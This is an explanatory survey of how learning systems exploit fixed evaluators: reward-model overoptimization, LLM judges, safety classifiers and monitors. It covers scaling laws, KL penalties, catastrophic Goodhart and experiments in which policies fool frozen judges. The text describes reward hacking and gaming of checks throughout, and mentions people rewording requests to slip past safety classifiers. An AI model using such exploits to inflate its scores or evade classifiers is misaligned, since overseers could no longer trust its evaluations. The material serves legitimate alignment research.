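# Static Judges and Adaptive Learners in AI Alignment: Reward Models, Safety Classifiers, Monitors and Benchmarks

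## What a static judge is and how a learner finds its errors

A static judge is an evaluator that stays the same while the system it evaluates adapts to it. It can be a neural network, a classifier or a fixed scoring procedure. AI developers rely heavily on such judges. They train language models against reward models, which predict how much a person would like a given answer, or against a second language model instructed to mark answers right or wrong. They put safety classifiers around deployed chatbots to block dangerous requests and replies. They also use monitors to check an AI agent's actions and flag misconduct, and on many benchmarks a language model grades the answers.

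The learner is whatever adapts to the judge's verdicts. The obvious case is a model in training, but the learner can also be a person who rewords a forbidden request until it gets past a classifier, or a developer who builds several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best score. The learner only has to move toward whatever passes, and it can do this without wanting to fool the judge or knowing that a judge exists.

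All judges make mistakes. Counting them requires a better verdict to compare against, called the gold label, which might be a checked answer, a human opinion or the output of a stronger judge. The mistake that harms training is the false positive, a bad output that the judge accepts. (For safety classifiers and monitors, "false positive" usually means the opposite, a harmless item that is flagged.) The learner raises the judge's score, called the proxy reward, instead of the quality that the score should measure.

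Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects the law to "static learned models" such as reward models. When a learner optimizes against such a model for too long, the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which the paper calls overoptimization.

The learner produces outputs, the judge evaluates them, and the learner shifts toward the kinds that passed, so each batch looks a bit different from the last. The judge's builders tested it on outputs from before this loop began. After enough rounds, the learner is producing kinds of outputs the judge was never tested on, and the old test results no longer apply. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model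 will reward length itself, and a language model trained on those scores will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen such overlong answers in other experiments of their own.

### How training pushes against a judge

A policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Training moves probability from some outputs to others, and the usual measure of how much the policy has changed is KL divergence, in units called nats. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the policy now produces only a kind of output it used to produce 2% of the time, the KL divergence is at least ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

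*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the standard training problem as finding the policy with the highest expected proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy within a limit K. The gold reward doesn't appear in the problem because nobody observes it. As K grows, the gold reward first rises and then falls.

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a judge without training anything. The developer draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 16 outputs moves the distribution by about 1.8 nats and picking the best of 1,000 moves it by about 5.9.

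GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does change the model. For each question the model writes a group of answers (64 in that paper), and the judge scores each one. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An accepted answer's advantage therefore depends on how the rest of its group scored. By the formula for groups of eight in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a lone accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, while six accepted answers get about 0.5 each. On hard questions, where honest attempts mostly fail, a trick that gets past the judge thus gets a large advantage.

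### Three kinds of adaptation

A model in gradient training produces many outputs and gets a score for each one. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran 150 to 250 training steps with 64 verdicts each. Lyu and colleagues ran 300 steps with 256 each, or 76,800 judged outputs in a single run. But training can only reinforce what the policy already produces, so a pattern that never appears in its outputs earns no reward, even if the judge would always accept it. Lyu and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call exposure, which is the number of outputs per step, multiplied by the share that show a given pattern and by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. At 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of outputs and is wrongly accepted half the time earns about 1.3 rewards per step.

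*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, states that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach whatever triggers it. A flaw that is harmless with one policy can therefore be ruinous with another. This matters in practice, at least for small models. When Lyu and colleagues sampled their starting policy 174,760 times, only 19 responses fell into any of 14 known families of tricks, such as answering with a lone "{" or with the bare claim that the answer is correct. They had to fine-tune the policy to use the tricks before they could study how the tricks spread, and in the runs without this fine-tuning the policy exploited nothing.

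An attacker trying to get past a safety classifier often learns only whether a request went through, and each try takes time and money and may get the attacker's account closed. But the attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas a pattern in training has to recur and keep being rewarded. A person can also reason about the judge and write an input that no policy would ever have sampled. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gives an example from the board game Go. FAR.AI researchers had trained a program to exploit a weakness in the superhuman Go program KataGo. A Go player on the team then adapted the strategy by hand, and after a few games of trial and error could often beat another strong program, Leela Zero. Other attackers can query a copy of the judge as often as they like, or have its weights and code.

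Developers who choose among versions get the least feedback, often a single number per version, and they may try only a few dozen. They can still overfit to the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a small set of human labels was the fixed standard, and developers adapted a language-model judge's prompt to match it. They tuned the prompt on 15 code directories until its verdicts matched the human ones 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the time. The developers overfit by keeping what scored well on a small sample, without attacking anything or using gradients.

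Results about one kind of adaptation may not apply to another. Even two methods that optimize against the same reward model can behave differently. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling and found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence, both to reach its best true quality and to go past it. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much pressure different methods apply. The difference between training and a human attacker is even larger. A training run that finds no exploits is weak evidence that a determined person would find none, and training might never find an exploit that took a person a week to work out.

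### A worked example

A judge that is accurate at first can end up rewarding almost nothing but errors, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that at the start 30% of a policy's outputs are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of these. Another 68% are ordinary errors, of which it accepts 5%. The last 2% are errors that share a flaw the judge always misses, so it accepts all of them. The judge's accuracy is then 27% (correct outputs it accepts) plus 64.6% (ordinary errors it rejects), or about 92%.

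Suppose the policy now adapts by a simple rule. In each round, the rule multiplies the share of each kind of output by the rate at which the judge accepts it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Correct | Missed flaw | Ordinary errors | Judge accepts | Judge's accuracy | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 68% | 32% | 92% | 0 |
| 1 | 83% | 6% | 10% | 82% | 85% | 0.7 |
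| 2 | 92% | 8% | 1% | 90% | 83% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 92% | 76% | 1.2 |
| 26 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 95% | 44% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 7% | 93% | 0% | 99% | 6% | 3.5 |

The first two rounds seem to go well. Each round cuts ordinary errors by a factor of twenty before rescaling, and correct outputs largely replace them. After that, nearly all the remaining outputs are either correct ones, which pass 90% of the time, or flawed ones that always pass. Correct outputs start out fifteen times as common as these flawed ones, but each round multiplies that ratio by 0.9, so the flawed ones are more common by round 26. By round 50, only 7% of outputs are correct.

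A judge's acceptance rate can rise without the learner's answers getting better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical treatment of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, shows that the acceptance rate never falls in an idealized model of training without random noise. This guarantee doesn't cover the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. In real runs, Wang found that acceptance rose while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

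The reweighting rule is crude, but it has some theoretical support. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO as a kind of natural selection, in which outputs gain or lose probability according to their relative advantage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that models repeatedly retrained on a selection of their own outputs converge on the region of highest reward, which in our example is the flaw.

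The outcome depends much more on the judge's acceptance rates than on how rare the flaw is at the start. If the flaw starts at 0.2% instead of 2%, it overtakes correct outputs only about 22 rounds later, because growth compounds (though in a real run, a pattern this rare might never come up). If the judge accepts 99% of correct outputs instead of 90%, the flaw needs about 270 rounds to draw level. If the judge accepted the flaw even slightly less often than correct outputs, the flaw would never overtake them.

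How the errors are distributed matters more than how many there are. If the same false positives are spread evenly, so that the judge accepts 7.7% of every kind of wrong output, its accuracy is still about 92%, but the share of correct outputs reaches 98% by round 2 and keeps climbing toward 100%. *Rate or Fate?* analyses this benign case. It defines J as the rate at which the judge accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and shows that as long as J stays positive, the judge's errors slow learning without reversing it. In the example with the blind spot, J starts at 0.82 but turns negative at round 2, because by then nearly all the remaining wrong outputs are ones the judge cannot catch.

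So a judge's accuracy on the starting outputs doesn't limit how much a policy can exploit it later. The judge in the table never changes, but its accuracy falls from 92% to 6% because accuracy depends on the outputs being judged, and those change. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues give a real example, in which the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems. The weaker model that judge was derived from was only 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in one run out of three. Because the tricks were planted, these runs are a poor guide to how often exploitation happens in practice, but the comparison between the two judges is fair because both faced the same starting policies.

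Studies of reward models show a similar but less stark result. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two accuracy levels, there exist reward models at those levels such that the more accurate one improves the policy much more slowly. The slower model gives the policy's early outputs nearly equal scores, which leaves the policy little to learn from.

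### The argument from exploitable helpers

If judges normally have hidden flaws, much alignment research depends on flawed judges, as FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Most proposals for aligning a powerful AI system, the main system, use other AI systems as helpers to train or check it. These helpers are exploitable, like all machine learning systems of the time. When a helper supplies the training signal, training partly rewards the main system for exploiting the helper.

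The evidence for the middle step came largely from Go. FAR.AI's adversary beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, after training with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers chose Go because they expected it to be a hard target, since the whole purpose of a Go program is to hold up against an opponent. They acknowledged that results in Go may not generalize. In 2023 they also made the broader claim that, to their knowledge, no machine learning system for a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

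Alignment schemes differ in how much pressure they put on the helper, and the essay rates their risk by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. It rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as high risk, along with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Imitation learning is rated low to medium because the main system gains little from fooling anyone when its task is to match human demonstrations, but this also limits it to roughly human performance. Auditing tools that only inspect a finished model get the same rating. The essay notes that even these tools come under some pressure if developers use the results to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings, because that is a form of selection by developers. It labels all these ratings as subjective.

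One reader objected in the comments that all this was true but mattered little. If a policy learns to exploit its reward model, the exploit shows up in the outputs that go to human raters, the raters mark it down, and the next version of the reward model stops rewarding it. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy produces, rather than withstand every possible input, and continual updating keeps it roughly right. Fragile judges would mean that developers need more human labels, but the reader thought that training already used labels efficiently and was becoming more efficient as models grew.

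One author agreed that enough rounds of correction would probably give an accurate reward model, but thought the number of rounds could be enormous if people have to correct most exploits one by one. Repeatedly updating the reward model amounts to adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and retrain it on the successful attacks. Researchers had been doing that deliberately for years, and their models remained vulnerable at practical levels of compute. He saw no reason why an accidental version should do better. He also expected that teaching a model to outperform people would take far more training steps than human raters could keep up with, so the policy would hack the reward model between updates.

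The other possible fix was the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. The same author called it the main reason he could see why training from human feedback might work without robust judges, since a policy that stays near its starting point is less likely to find outputs the judge scores wrongly. But it is also less likely to learn anything new, and if the starting model is misaligned, the penalty keeps the policy close to that model. Gao and colleagues had found that in their setup the penalty worked much like stopping the training early, with no measurable gain in true quality for a given distance moved, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. In the worked example, a limit of 1.1 nats would stop the policy at its best point, with 92% of outputs correct, while a limit of 1.9 would leave about half correct. Choosing the right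 limit requires gold labels, because the judge's own scores don't show where it is.

The two never settled whether a hacked reward model is dangerous or merely wasteful. The reader expected such failures to be harmless and to appear early, when companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix them. The author worried that once training has rewarded some bad behaviour, later corrections might only teach the system to hide it better. In a later exchange he conceded that in ordinary training from human feedback, with regular updates, the worst case was probably a useless policy that moves from one exploit to the next. He remained concerned about tasks that people cannot judge, where no rater can penalize the exploit. Neither side had measurements of how fast policies find exploits compared with how fast updates remove them. They hardly disagreed about a judge that nobody updates. The reader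 also thought that optimizing against one was probably hopeless without very strong limits on how far the policy may move.

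## Frozen reward models in training from human preferences

In training from human feedback, developers usually fit a reward model to human choices, freeze it, and then train the policy to score well on it.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give either one a mark. So developers sample pairs of answers from an early version of the policy and ask annotators which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, published in the statistics journal *Biometrika* in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

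P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. The chance is 73% if the first response's reward is one point higher, and 95% if it is three points higher. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that gives a single number. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −ln P(chosen over rejected). A pair's loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below.

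Training then maximizes the policy's average reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The exact solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If λ is 0.5, a one-point reward advantage over another output multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4.

A reward model's scores are least reliable for kinds of answers that annotators rarely compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show this with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. If annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once, the third has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the scores that best fit the data put it infinitely far ahead of the first, and no finite KL penalty can stop the policy from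 choosing it. Real reward models are neural networks, which generalize from one answer to similar ones, and developers often train them for only one pass over the data, so their scores stay finite. But the scores are still unreliable for outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where surface features such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting dominate, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

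### The 2022 scaling laws

Measuring this effect with people would require fresh human labels at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then fitted smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. By scoring the policy's outputs with the gold model, they could track true quality, as defined by that model, throughout training.

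They write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. Two simple curves fit the gold reward:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The second curve does not hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

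For best-of-n, the gain in quality is αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out.

The formula KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n converts d into a number of samples, n. If a share u of outputs have a lower proxy score than a given output, picking the best of n makes that output n·u^(n−1) times as likely. The formula is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. For n = 1,000, KL is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, so d is about 2.43. If quality peaked there, the gain would vanish at d = 4.86, or 23.6 nats, which would take about 50 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n is hard to over-optimize by accident.

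Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way. Its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By these formulas, a run about 2.7 times as long as the ideal one would end with no gain. Overshooting the best distance by half loses only about 11% of the peak gain, compared with 25% for best-of-n.

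The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not change the gold score, but four times as much new data improved it substantially. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and so gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

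Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, where the link between score and quality weakens. Their reason is that random noise in the scores can't explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, each normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of every gain in proxy reward is real. The policy would improve more slowly than its score suggests, but it would keep improving.

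Because the gold model defines true quality, the experiment cannot show what happens when annotators themselves prefer answers that only look good. The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture, so they may share errors that the gold score would miss.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The shape of the curve has held up well, even for methods without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) train the policy on the preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithmic form isn't firmly established. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made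 it worse.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the start can gain more than σ√(2K), which explains why quality rises in proportion to d at first. The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as √ln(2M).

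In practice, more data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula also implies that the KL limit should grow with ln M, so ten times as much data justifies raising it by about 2.3 nats. Beyond that limit, the policy is optimizing against scores that the data can't support.

The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation across dataset sizes, far more than a formula in which gains grow with √M. The trend persisted when noise flipped about a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M). The experiments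 reweighted or selected from a fixed pool of answers and never trained a policy, so it is still unknown whether the formula holds in reinforcement learning.

These results concern the size of the peak, but the harm beyond it also depends on which comparisons the proxy gets wrong. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies the gold-and-proxy design to reward models that write out a verdict, and notes that some pairs of answers affect the policy's update differently from others. Two proxies that disagree with the gold model equally often can therefore push the policy in different directions.

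Few researchers expect a better reward model to remove the problem entirely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls overoptimization unavoidable as long as the reward comes from a learned model.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but an error can be so large that exploiting it takes almost no movement. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the judge's error. They show that whether the policy can exploit errors this way depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

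When the proxy reward has heavy tails, a policy can increase it by any amount with almost no KL divergence from the original policy. The policy takes the outputs that score above a high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the combined probability these outputs had originally. Because the tails are heavy, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises.

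Suppose, for example, that the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average score by more than one point, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from the original policy. If it produces outputs that score above a million one time in ten thousand, its average rises by more than 100 points, with a divergence of only 0.003 nats. If scores are normally distributed, raising the average by δ standard deviations requires a divergence of at least δ²/2 nats, so a gain of 100 standard deviations would require at least 5,000 nats.

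The policy in the example gives its usual answers 9,999 times out of 10,000, so its true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds whenever true quality is light-tailed. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the outcome, in which a policy gets unlimited proxy reward but has no more true value than the starting policy. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they reach the same conclusion for a learner that accepts any output whose score exceeds a threshold, so the weakness isn't specific to KL divergence.

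If the errors X are light-tailed and independent of true quality V, the KL penalty works. The best policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/λ), which is exp(V/λ) times exp(X/λ). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect how V is distributed, so good outputs gain probability just as they would under a perfect judge. Some of the KL divergence comes from raising X, which doesn't improve quality. But if V has no upper limit, its average under the policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

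The catastrophic result proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A policy that samples tens of thousands of outputs is unlikely to produce one that occurs once in a billion, unless milder versions of the same error lead it there. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow large if λ is fixed. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL, which some systems approximate by adjusting λ during training. Once the policy reaches the cap, it can still raise its score by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse.

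They also checked the tails of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling only, 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had generated. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched directly for inputs that Starling would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. This is encouraging, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

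Kwa and colleagues think that, if real errors are light-tailed, Gao and colleagues saw quality fall because the errors are not independent of quality, and the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They show with a small example that errors can do harm even when they average zero at every quality level. In the example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge makes errors only on middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores go almost entirely to overrated middling answers, so as selection becomes stricter, it stops finding excellent ones. Light tails are therefore not enough to make a KL penalty safe, and nobody has shown that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality.

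### How much the penalty helps in practice

Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from a KL penalty beyond what early stopping gives, but newer experiments find one. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 policies of three sizes against frozen reward models. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and also provided the gold labels by comparing the trained policy's answers with reference answers. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty and stopped runs early, so the reported win rates leave out most of the damage from training too long.

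| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Without a penalty, the two smaller policies gained almost nothing from training. The KL penalty added between 4 and 9 points. The gradient penalty did better, and it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. It discourages the policy from settling where small changes to its parameters would change the score sharply, because the researchers expect the reward model's errors to form narrow peaks. They acknowledge that the penalty could fail if a reward model had broad regions of wrongly high scores, and might steer the policy into them.

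Another of their results also suggests that distance from the start is the wrong thing to limit. On a summarization task, they periodically replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. The win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 62% to 78%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve. In theory, training with several such resets has the same optimum as training with one weaker penalty. No strength of the ordinary penalty did as well for the Pythia model, however, so the path that training takes evidently matters as well as the distance it covers.

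Dropping the KL penalty can still be risky. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared KL-penalized training with an objective that rewards varied outputs and has no reference policy. The penalized runs stayed stable, while the alternative was prone to overoptimization. KL divergence didn't reliably predict the damage. Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized badly at similar KL divergences, so a KL limit that is safe for one model may be too loose for another.

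The teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it, according to Ackermann and colleagues. They link the trend toward removal to tasks where a rule sets the reward, such as checking the final answer to a mathematics problem, and warn that removing the penalty risks reward hacking when the judge is a learned model.

### How large the losses are now

Reward models have become much more accurate since 2022. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model averages 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for its predecessor of the same size. The new 0.6-billion-parameter model scores about as well as the older 27-billion-parameter one.

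These benchmarks mostly don't test answers designed to exploit the judge. *HARVE* (2026) tests such answers by pairing good answers with hacked ones. Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model had at least one clear weakness. When the hack was to remove hedges, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21% of the time. Training a policy against that model would strongly reward sounding certain. Larger models weren't always more robust, as the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of hack.

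Training runs show how much a policy exploits this weakness. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO against a frozen 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, using a light KL penalty. They measured quality on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers with its own and the score corrects for length. The win rate peaked early, then fell to 41.9% by the third pass through the training prompts (an appendix gives 43.2%). DPO and SimPO, two similar methods that use no reward model, reached 40.3% and 44.7%. So by the third pass, reinforcement learning against a modern frozen reward model had no clear advantage over these methods.

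The same researchers also tried a frozen judge that scores answers along three dimensions, with a controller that steps in when one dimension starts to dominate training. This raised the win rate to 56.5%. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, runs without the controller were 3.7 points behind after three passes and 8.7 points behind after five. With a 2-billion-parameter judge, the gap after five passes was 10.9 points.

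In these studies, freezing the preference model typically lowers the win rate by several points, and by around ten in longer runs. This loss is serious but far from a collapse. However, the policies had at most 8 billion parameters, and language models supplied the gold labels. If those models share a reward model's bias toward confident or polished answers, the true losses are larger than the measured ones.

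Much worse failures occur with process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and usually learn from correctness labels instead of preferences. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), GRPO against one such frozen model raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while the policy's accuracy stayed near zero. With another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%, as the policy collapsed into a narrow set of outputs. When the researchers reworded the first policy's solutions to competition problems without changing the mathematics, the average reward dropped from 0.64 to 0.47. About 43% of the reward gained in training therefore came from how the solutions were written.

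## Language models judging right and wrong answers during training

When a question has a known answer, developers can replace the preference model with a short program that compares the policy's answer with the correct one. These checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones because they may not recognize equivalent answers written differently, such as "180 minutes" and "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on mathematics problems and found that they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. The checkers did worse on answers from stronger models, and one rejected more than half of the correct answers to a set of general science questions.

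A language model can often detect when two differently written answers are equivalent. Huang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with this combination, compared with 55.0% after training with the rules alone. No rule exists for other tasks, such as open-ended research or summarizing long documents.

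Some of these judges receive a reference answer and only have to decide whether the policy's answer agrees with it. They can accept strings that contain no answer at all, such as a single colon. Others receive just the question and the policy's solution, and have to work out whether the solution is right. These judges tend to accept fluent solutions that contain a mistake.

### Judges that see no reference answer

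Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible a solution looks. The more often a policy is wrong, the more it can gain from this. Suppose the policy answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly, and the judge accepts a fraction *t* of the correct answers and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*f* of all answers, which exceeds the true accuracy by at most 1 − *a*. A policy that is right 90% of the time can therefore inflate its score by at most 10 percentage points, while one that is right 20% of the time can inflate it by up to 80.

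Zhou's main experiment came close to this limit. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection in a format that left it little room to reason and kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model judged the answers, and training then favoured the accepted answers over the rejected ones. After two rounds, the acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy was still about 20%. When the models could reason step by step, they got 76% to 88% of problems right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

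The judge's reward caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the judge's overestimate did not grow and accuracy rose by 3 points. But training on the judge's reward did not always lead to exploitation. In a repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

### How fast and how deeply policies fool a frozen judge

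Zhou's experiment used one model as both policy and judge. Wang used separate models, training policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on GSM8K against eight frozen judges, in 12 policy-judge pairs. The judge read the problem and the solution, then answered Yes or No when asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a calibrated version of how strongly the judge favoured Yes. Training had no KL penalty.

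Every judge accepted some wrong answers from the start, so Wang measured how much worse it became. If FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, the fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR at start) / (1 − FPR at start).

The value h is 0 if the judge does no worse than at the start, and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge first accepted 26.5% of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers and later accepted 86%. Its acceptance rate rose by 59.5 of a possible 73.5 percentage points, so h was about 0.8.

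In the table, onset is the typical step at which h first reached 0.3 and stayed there for two consecutive measurements. The plateau is the average h over steps 101 to 150. Judge quality is the judge's AUC before training, which is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 would be guessing. Accuracy is measured on problems the policy never trained on.

| Judge | Policy | Judge quality | Onset (step) | Plateau | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
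|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
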